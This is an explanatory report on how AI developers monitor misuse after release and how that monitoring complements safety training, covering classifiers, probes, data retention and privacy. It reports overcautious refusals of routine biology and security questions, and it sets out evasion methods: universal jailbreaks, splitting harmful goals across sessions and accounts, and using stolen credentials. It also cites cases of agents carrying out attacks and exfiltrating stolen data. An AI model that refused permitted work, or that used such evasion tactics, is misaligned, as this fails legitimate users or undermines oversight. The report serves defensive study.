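# Monitoring how people misuse AI systems after release, and how it complements safety training

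## What post hoc monitoring is and where it sits among AI safety measures

Post hoc monitoring means analyzing records of how people used an AI system, after the model has replied, to find misuse and act on it. Large developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use it alongside the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They often call it offline monitoring or offline detection. It deals with people who use a model to do harm. Damaging actions that a model takes without being asked are a separate problem and have separate monitors.

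Some misuse is visible only across multiple exchanges. For example, a user who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing the site's interface, or may be running a click farm, which fakes clicks on advertisements to defraud advertising systems. The request is the same in both cases, so a model that sees only one click has no grounds to refuse it. The account's history shows the difference, because a tester clicks around a site under construction while a fraudster clicks on the same advertisements all day. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) used this example to explain why Anthropic had stopped relying only on scores for individual interactions.

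### Before, during and after a request

Training-time safety means changes a developer makes to the model itself before release, such as teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Typically, people or other AI models rate its answers to such requests, and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls safety training the first line of defence, but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The training applies to every user of the model, but the developer has to use example requests, without knowing who will send the real ones or what they will do with the answers.

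Testing also belongs to this stage. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail before real attackers do. Often they look for a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In expert testing, specialists in a field such as biology or computer security assess the model's uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. Test results can delay a release or change the safeguards that accompany it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company tested its computer-use tool before launch and concluded that it could increase spam, so it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. But testers can only look for harms that somebody has thought of, and they are not the people who will later misuse the product.

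While the system is handling a request, the developer can still stop the harm with a real-time safeguard, a check that can block or reroute the request or the reply. Many of these checks rely on a classifier, a model that scores all or part of a conversation for a kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a system in which, if a classifier blocks a request to the company's Claude Fable 5 model, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, takes the request instead.

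A real-time safeguard works on the actual request, which no tester had, but it must decide quickly and cover all the traffic. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's input and output. Checking every step of a long task with a second large model is often too slow and too expensive. One cheaper design is the activation probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals instead of its text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the company Reflection AI. With 64 people using the model at once and an extra processor running the probe, the model's output slowed by only 0.6%.

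Once a model has replied, the developer can no longer withhold the reply, but has time to examine it alongside much more information. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that offline monitors perform better than real-time classifiers because they are not bound by the same limits on computing and delay, but that they cannot intervene right away in a particular case. An analyst can use a slower, stronger model to review the record, read weeks of one account's activity, or compare it with other accounts and with reports from outside the company. If the analyst finds misuse, the developer can warn the user, restrict the account or close it, and can use the case to improve filters and later training.

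The value of such a late response depends on how the harm unfolds. Closing an account the next day achieves little if the person needed only one answer. In its threat model for biological and similar weapons, Anthropic assumes that harm develops more slowly. The biosecurity specialists it consulted thought most of the risk lay in help with long processes that need repeated interactions. A ban partway through such a project removes the help the person would have needed next.

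The wider view matters most against decomposition, the splitting of a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes this in its threat model, where a user can combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful whole. Detecting it requires stateful monitoring, which assesses a request together with earlier ones from one or more accounts. When several accounts are involved, it also requires linkage, meaning evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same person or group. Both depend on keeping records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then immediately discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts.

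Persistent attempts at misuse also show up only across a series of requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, and Anthropic cites this pattern as a reason for keeping prompts and replies for a time. Monitoring a series of requests can also reveal unauthorized distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another without the provider's permission. Each question may be ordinary, so the evidence is in their number and pattern.

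Software can flag suspicious activity in such cases, but people usually have to work out what is going on. Threat intelligence is the investigation of who is behind an attack, how they work and what they want. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's team starts from detection tools, outside partners or public sources, and tries to identify the actor "where the evidence allows". An investigator may have ample evidence that an account broke the rules and still not know whose account it is.

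Developers use several safeguards together so that one may catch what another misses, an approach they call a layered safety stack or "defence in depth". The layers help only to the extent that they fail on different cases. A disguised request that fools the model may well also fool a classifier trained on the same examples. Post hoc monitoring is more likely to fail on different cases because it uses the user's history as well as the message.

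### Where the line blurs

Post hoc monitoring overlaps with real-time safeguards when a past finding changes how the system handles later requests. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and lift them after a period with few or no violations. The same prompt can then be answered on one account and blocked on another. OpenAI changes the behaviour of the model itself. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts that it rates as higher risk based on past behaviour.

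Researchers have also tried to analyse activity across accounts sooner. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) matches each new transcript, as it arrives, to groups of related transcripts from other accounts. Once a group crosses a threshold, a language model reads the related sessions together and judges whether they look like a misuse campaign. The paper argues for speed because an attack succeeds if the monitor recognises it only afterwards. This is persuasive for an attack by software agents that finishes in hours, but less so for a fraud that runs for months.

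Post hoc monitoring differs from real-time safeguards in when the analysis takes place. If a developer studies a completed exchange and then tightens the account's filters, the study is post hoc monitoring and the tightened filters are a real-time safeguard. A system that compares live requests with stored ones before letting them through is also a real-time safeguard. Monitoring that draws on earlier requests, called stateful monitoring, can therefore be done post hoc or in real time.

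### How to tell whether a monitor is any good

A classifier produces a score, and someone must choose the score at which it raises a flag. Four quantities describe the result. In this invented example, a monitor has checked 1,000 conversations, of which 20 were misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent use | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

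- Recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent use that it flags: 15 of 980, or about 1.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are misuse: 15 of 30, or 50%.
- The base rate is how common misuse is among everything monitored: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision. This monitor flags a very small share of innocent users, but half of its flags are wrong because innocent conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Readers therefore can't work out what share of flags were mistakes from a published false-positive rate alone. They also need the base rate of misuse, which nobody knows exactly in real traffic because misuse that every monitor missed isn't counted.

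The probe from Reflection AI is a typical example of how papers report such results. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless traces (records of an AI agent's work) in a validation set. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test data, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The 93.1% is recall, measured over chunks of traces, and the 5% is a ceiling on the false positive rate, measured over whole traces. The two figures together do not give the precision that a developer would see on live traffic.

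Lowering the threshold raises recall but produces more false positives, and the right balance depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic deliberately has its real-time cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and it widened this "safety margin" for Fable 5. Each mistaken block leaves a legitimate user without an answer. In post hoc monitoring, a flag may lead only to a second look, which takes an analyst's time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. If a flag automatically closes an account, however, a false positive is far more serious than one blocked reply.

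### How the practice developed

In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that lets outside software send text to GPT-3 models running on OpenAI's computers. One reason it gave for choosing an API was that it could respond to misuse more easily, whereas nobody can adjust access to an openly released model that turns out to have harmful uses (OpenAI, 2020). It promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Much of the control still came beforehand, as OpenAI admitted only approved customers and reviewed every application before it went live. When it dropped the waiting list in November 2021, it credited progress on its safeguards, including monitoring for misuse, application review and a content filter (OpenAI, 2021).

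OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) was the first substantial account of what such monitoring found. It reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but the misuse it found included spam promotions for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of generated text out of concern about long misleading articles, but a pilot study then showed that such limits had little effect on rule violations. The report doesn't break down the hundreds of actors by type of misuse or estimate how many others went unnoticed, so it cannot show how well the monitoring worked. But it is good evidence that OpenAI's forecast of misuse was wrong in ways that only real use revealed.

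Anthropic's early practice looked much like ordinary platform moderation. Its undated statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes counting violations for each user and customer, acting automatically when counts reach set thresholds, and queuing hard cases for human review.

Regular public reporting began in 2024. That February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company, working with Microsoft, had closed accounts belonging to five groups with links to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly wanted translation, searches of public information, help with coding errors and simple programming, which a request-time filter would be unlikely to block. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May, described five campaigns to sway public opinion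 under false identities. In several of these, the models refused some requests, but the operators got other material and continued until investigators closed their accounts. After two years of such reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that these operations seldom use only one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model.

Those investigations concerned particular actors. Anthropic's *Clio*, announced in December 2024, introduced a tool that groups conversations by topic so analysts can notice kinds of misuse nobody had listed in advance. The summarising method of Sumers and colleagues followed two months later.

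By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were presenting after-the-fact analysis as a standing part of their defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption" as the layers of its approach to cyber abuse. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for Fable 5, along with classifiers, access controls and safety training. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in Anthropic's figures for the previous six months. Those totals cover every kind of policy violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they do not show how much dangerous misuse has grown.

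## Why a developer watches use after release as well as training the model

If training could make a model refuse every harmful request and answer every honest one, a developer would have little reason to study records of use after release. There are four main arguments that training alone falls short of this, some stronger than others. The main argument against relying on monitoring is that it comes too late.

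### Intent and context lie outside the prompt

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer can serve an honest or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to break into a system that runs it. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own networks, do much of what criminals do. Anthropic writes that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A user can state both in a prompt, but the model has no way to check them.

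When a model can judge a request only by its wording, small changes in wording can determine whether it answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model two questions requesting the same figures for igniting a firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the question written like a technical specification but refused the other, which was slightly blunter.

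Training the model to refuse the whole subject would also block honest users. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The models refused routine biology tasks at significant rates and still failed to recognise many of the concealed threats. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that security firms working with OpenAI similarly complained that earlier GPT models sometimes refused their dual-use questions.

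Better training can reduce this problem. Yuan and colleagues trained models to judge their own answers instead of the user's intent. During training, the reward for each answer was its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so a fully unsafe answer got no reward however helpful it was. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on plainly malicious prompts about the same. But GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures requested in the fireworks question and offered general advice, and a licensed professional would get the same reply as an arsonist. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which varied the apparent intent of a prompt while keeping the task fixed, found that a minor paraphrase can still change how models behave.

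Filters can also burden users less than critics fear. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused only 0.05% of production traffic, or one in every 2,000 requests. But that average includes the great majority of users, who never ask about anything dangerous. If specialists in a sensitive field sent one in every 1,000 requests and received all the refusals, the system would refuse half of their requests.

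Monitoring can use context that a single prompt lacks, though sometimes even the full record is ambiguous. In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites press reports that he had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The paper uses the case to show that harm can be invisible in any one request. But a hobby shooter might ask all three questions, and an investigator who read them beforehand would have had little reason to act. The paper's other example, a scheme to win remote jobs under false identities, is a stronger case for monitoring. Each cover letter or interview answer looks innocent on its own, so the provider had to compare many sequences of requests to recognise the fraud.

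Monitoring can also let a developer refuse fewer doubtful requests, because it can check later how the model is used. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that declines fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that access may come with limits where the company cannot see how customers use the model, for example where it keeps no records. This reason for monitoring seems the strongest form of the argument from context, because it holds even if training keeps improving.

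### Tests cover a tiny share of use

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A failure rate at that bound would produce about 30,000 failures over 100 million conversations.

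The calculation gives only an upper limit, so the true number could be zero. It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of later conversations, but safety testers mostly write harmful requests, so their results apply only to harmful requests. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, 100 million conversations contain 100,000 of them, and the upper limit is 30 failures instead of 30,000.

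But attackers also choose their requests deliberately. They keep trying, and they share what works. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that works across many harmful requests. Once such a method circulates, a failure rate from earlier tests does little to predict how often the model will fail.

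Developers can learn more from a test set than the number of failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to draw out a harmful answer, even when it does not do so on a given try. Small probabilities add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

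The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They found that the highest elicitation probability, p, rises with the number of prompts, and that −log(−log p) increases roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used only 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

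This partly answers the argument from sampling, because a developer can learn about failures that its tests have not yet produced. The evidence is limited because Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, simulated attackers who did not adapt, and drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. They suggest also applying the method to live traffic, where the highest probability observed so far would indicate how close a model is to a dangerous failure. Even a perfect forecast would give only a failure rate, so the developer would still need usage records to find out who received the harmful answer.

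### Misuse that developers did not foresee

Early on, OpenAI prepared for political disinformation but found spam for dubious medical products, and there are more recent parallels. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. It sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every action fitted a category, but the categories did not show which attackers were the most dangerous.

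The group with the highest risk score ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its distinguishing feature was software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack by itself, which the catalogue had no entry for. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to look for signs of the riskiest behaviour.

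The study is good evidence that real use can expose gaps in a developer's categories, but weaker evidence about misuse in general, because the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Security researchers had also warned about automated attacks in general terms, so the surprising part was how this group carried them out.

Monitors can have the same blind spots as training. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that nobody can know every harmful intention in advance, so any written set of safety rules is incomplete. Open-ended study of usage records is therefore better suited to finding unexpected misuse than scoring them against a fixed list.

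### Bans and filters are quicker to deploy

Retraining changes how a model behaves for everyone, so the developer has to test the new version before releasing it. A ban affects one account and takes effect at once, although its owner may open another. A new filter takes longer than a ban but less time than retraining. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often adjust its classifiers to fix a weakness within one to ten days. A fundamental flaw may take weeks or months to fix.

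*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a quick filter can stop jailbreaks, assuming that a monitor had caught one successful example of each of six strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers used these to retrain a small classifier that checks incoming prompts. On average across three language models, attacks of the same type then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions of the attacks succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The classifier blocked only slightly more innocent prompts than before.

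The attacks in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the defence works might design attacks to evade it. The result also depends on detecting the first successful attack through monitoring.

The speed advantage of filters over retraining could shrink. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates both its filters and its model every 24 hours. If real developers could do that safely, filters would lose much of their advantage, but bans would keep theirs because they require no training.

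### A reply cannot be recalled

By the time a developer finds misuse and acts on it, the user already has the model's reply. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can take back once it has left the victim's network. They score monitors on whether the first alarm comes after an AI agent's first harmful step and before the attack is complete. In one of their records, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 71 would correctly identify the attack but come too late to prevent any of it.

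Monitoring is more likely to interrupt misuse when the person needs the model for longer. If a misuse campaign needs T days of help and the developer has a probability h of catching it each day, the chance that it escapes for all T days is (1 − h)ᵀ, so the chance of interrupting it is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. With h at 5%, the developer interrupts about 79% of 30-day campaigns but only 5% of those that last a day.

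| Days of help needed | h = 1% | h = 5% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% | 79% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | over 99% |
| 90 | 60% | 99% | over 99% |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The daily chance of detection is the same for every campaign and does not change over time.
- Each day is independent of the others, so a monitor that missed a campaign yesterday has a fresh chance today.
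- The developer acts on the day it detects the misuse.
- A ban ends the campaign, and the person cannot continue on another account or with another company's model.

Most of these assumptions overstate how well monitoring works. Suppose the monitor never detects half of all campaigns and has a 10% chance each day of detecting each of the others. The average daily chance is still 5%, but the share of 30-day campaigns that the developer interrupts falls from 79% to 48%. If the ban instead comes ten days after detection, only detections in the first 20 days help, and the share falls from 79% to 64%. On the other hand, if the daily chance of detection rises as evidence builds up, the table understates the share of long campaigns that the developer interrupts.

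The formula also treats any interruption before the last day as a complete success. That suits a project such as building a weapon, where the harm comes at the end, but fraud does damage every day. If a fraudster does equal damage on each of 30 days and h is 5%, the expected damage before the ban is about 16 days' worth, so monitoring prevents a little under half. If the fraud would otherwise run for a year, the expected damage is about 20 days' worth, and monitoring prevents around 95%. Monitoring prevents none of the harm done by a single reply, although the developer may still be able to warn a victim or stop the next person from trying the same thing.

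T is the number of days on which a person needs the model, which can be far fewer than the days the whole project takes. Anthropic's threat model for biological and similar weapons assumes dozens of requests over weeks or months, but the company acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. It considers this less likely, left such cases out of its main analysis, and says its protection against them is weaker. Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the assumption of prolonged help, which becomes harder to defend as models do more work per request.

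Clymer and colleagues find a similar limit using a more detailed simulation. In it, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats a developer's safeguards while amateurs are partway through attempts at large-scale harm, each of which takes at least two weeks. With their example values, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that responds within a month is in time. If the jailbreak let people cause such harm within days, a month would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues conclude that their argument is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm. Peng and colleagues likewise write that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one output can cause substantial harm.

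### Could monitoring become an excuse?

Critics could reasonably worry that a company will release a badly trained model and promise to catch the misuse later. The company would earn money from the release while other people bore the harm, and outsiders could not easily check the promise. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and types of risk, and that testers could jailbreak some quickly and cheaply. It warns that someone blocked by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help. Close monitoring by one company does little to prevent that.

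One answer is to decide on release first and count monitoring only for the protection it has been shown to provide. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that does not release a model if the estimated risk is above a set threshold. The developer's estimate counts bans only for how long they delay an attacker, which a separate team measures by trying to get around the identity checks. After release, the developer keeps testing and restricts access if the risk is about to pass the threshold. Under such a rule, monitoring could not justify releasing a model that would cause grave harm through a single reply, because a later ban would not lower that risk.

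The rule is only as reliable as the numbers used in it. Clymer and colleagues call their own risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and a company that wants to release a model can choose favourable values for them. There is some evidence that companies with monitoring do not always go ahead with a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But Anthropic chose to do this, and its competitors do not have to do the same.

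Monitoring also works better when the earlier safeguards are strong, which gives a developer a practical reason not to neglect them. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked testers to get past an early version of its real-time classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. An attacker who has to work that long leaves many failed attempts for a monitor to find. If the model had answered without resistance, the record might contain only eight short exchanges.

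## What gets recorded, and whose use stays out of sight

Post hoc monitoring can only use records the provider has kept. Those records depend on the product, the contract and the user's settings, and some use leaves the developer with no record.

### What a request leaves behind

When someone signs up for ChatGPT, OpenAI creates an account record. The company's *US privacy policy* lists the person's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and past transactions as account data. When the person sends a request, OpenAI receives the time, browser type, device identifiers and internet (IP) address, from which it estimates a rough location. It also collects the text of the request and any files the person uploads.

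When the model works as an agent, the record also covers its actions. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the model's steps on a task, screen captures from the browser it controls, and cookies holding the user's website login information. Agents that outside developers build on an API produce similar records. The model issues a tool call, which is an instruction to another piece of software, and the result usually returns to the model as new input, so the provider receives both. The provider does not see what the person later does with the result on another machine.

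The provider then adds its own safety scores. For example, OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs for its API may contain prompts, replies and the outputs of the classifiers that scored them.

An investigator needs the text to work out what someone was doing, and the account, payment and network data to work out whether two accounts are linked. Those details can be misleading because people give false names and pay with other people's cards, and everyone in an office may share one IP address.

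### How long the companies keep it

Retention periods differ between consumer products and APIs. The consumer periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and privacy policy, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice. The API periods come from OpenAI's guide for developers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Additional usage policies*.

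| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged, banned or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Possibly longer after a ban, with no fixed limit |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
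| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if necessary to protect the service or other people |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |

Users can shorten some of these periods. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and also keeps chats for 72 hours when Gemini users turn off the setting that saves their activity.

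These periods limit how far back a monitor can look. If a person sends ten relevant requests, one every ten days, a provider that deletes everything after 30 days holds about three of them at any time. One that deletes them after 55 days holds five or six, and one that deletes them after 72 hours never holds more than one, while an 18-month record would contain all ten.

Keeping flagged conversations for longer doesn't solve this. When a project is split into parts that look harmless, the classifier doesn't flag them, so they are deleted on schedule. Anthropic can also keep safety scores for five years longer than the text they are based on. An analyst may then see that an account once scored highly but have no way to check whether the classifier was right.

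### Who may read it

Software does most of the reading of retained conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, by default no employee can read the conversations retained from business customers of its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it. Each access adds an entry to a log that the reviewers cannot change.

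Google has human reviewers, including outside contractors, read a subset of consumer Gemini chats to improve the product and deal with abuse. Users can opt out of review for product improvement but not for safety. Google removes the link to the user's account before it sends a chat to contractors. Access is narrower on the Gemini API, where only authorised Google employees may review flagged material.

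OpenAI tells consumers that it monitors their content to prevent misuse, and that it passes personal data to vendors that provide safety and support services. If the account belongs to an employer's ChatGPT workspace, the employer's administrators may also be able to read the chats.

### Customers with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. Automated systems can still check each request as it passes through, but they cannot compare it with earlier ones. This leaves them open to decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives one exception: the company keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

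OpenAI offers zero retention only to business and API customers it has approved, which reduces the risk of leaving their use unrecorded. But approving an organisation does not vet each employee, or anyone who steals its login details.

Anthropic decided that the risk was too great for its strongest models. In June 2026 it began requiring 30 days' data retention for Claude Fable 5 and for Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. It also expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

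In September, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention after all, until a replacement system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the option to Fable 5.2, released in November, and restricts it to customers' own internal applications. Some businesses can use Anthropic's best widely available model without leaving the records that the company had called essential. The restriction to internal use keeps out the general public, but it does little to stop a dishonest employee from misusing the model. Allowing zero retention again also suggests that commercial pressure can lead a developer to reopen a gap in its records that it had closed for safety reasons.

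OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it promises those customers written notice in advance, which would also warn a customer who was causing the risk.

### Resold models and stolen credentials

Cloud companies resell access to other developers' models, so what gets recorded depends on the reseller's rules as well as the developer's. Google keeps logs of every prompt and reply for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or OpenAI's recent GPT families, unless the developer has approved an exemption. Google and the developers run automated tools on those logs. Customers must agree to share the data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 through Google's cloud.

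For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement, typically large organisations, are exempt from this logging by default. If someone misused a stolen login from an exempt customer, Google would therefore have less evidence than if the login came from a customer without the exemption.

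Even complete logs may be split among companies. Anthropic says that data from customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service stays with Amazon. A person who uses Claude through Amazon, through Google and directly from Anthropic could leave three partial records, and an analyst who sees only one might find nothing unusual.

Apps built on a model can also hide individual users from the model's developer. A company that builds a tutoring app on an API may have a million users but only one account with the developer. The developer can see a harmful prompt without knowing which user sent it, so it has to ask the app company for help or cut off everyone. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. Anthropic may also let products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers, which extends the blind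 spot to companies that have no direct contract with Anthropic.

When someone uses stolen credentials, the records identify the victim. The account name and payment details are genuine, so the clues are likely to be changes in behaviour, such as a law firm's account suddenly being used to scan networks at night. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. If the victim has zero retention, the provider also lacks the earlier conversations that would show normal use.

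### Models that anyone can download

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. A company that hosts the model for others may keep logs, but the developer doesn't receive them and has no user accounts to close if someone misuses the model.

The Chinese developer Moonshot therefore had to reduce the risk of misuse before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

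The change had a modest effect. The model's shortfall from a perfect score doubled, from 9.5 to 19 points, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. Much of what the test measures is probably general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary work. The change also makes the model less useful to security staff who wanted it for defence. Other people now have the weights, so they can train the model further and may restore some of what Moonshot removed.

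Downloadable models also limit what monitoring can achieve on hosted ones. An attacker banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can switch to the best downloadable model, losing only whatever extra capability the company's model had. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index. Bans prevent less misuse as the gap between it and the closed models narrows.

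### The privacy objection

People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, failing marriages and trouble with the police. To find the small share of conversations that involve misuse, a monitor has to scan far more that don't, so nearly everyone whose messages it scans has done nothing wrong.

Monitoring could have a chilling effect, in which people avoid legitimate questions because they think somebody may be watching. In its privacy notice, Google asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That is sensible advice, but people may need to share such details to get useful help. The size of the effect is hard to measure because a question that someone decides not to ask isn't recorded.

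Stored conversations can also leak. The risk grows as agents do more, since their records may include source code, private documents or the login cookies that Google lists. An intruder who copied these records could read the chats and gain access to other services. A provider's assurances about who may open the files offer no protection after a break-in.

Governments and courts can demand the records too. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with authorities to comply with the law, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken the law or OpenAI's rules. This sharing includes referrals to the police. When Google announced in 2024 that it would log paid use of the Gemini API for 55 days, it said it would also use the logs for legally required disclosures. The software developer Simon Willison said this sounded as if somebody could subpoena them.

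A deletion schedule does not always protect users either. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told users that the order did not change whether it trained on their data, but they could no longer count on a deleted conversation disappearing within 30 days. The case had nothing to do with misuse, so it supports the critics' argument that once records exist, people can demand them for other purposes.

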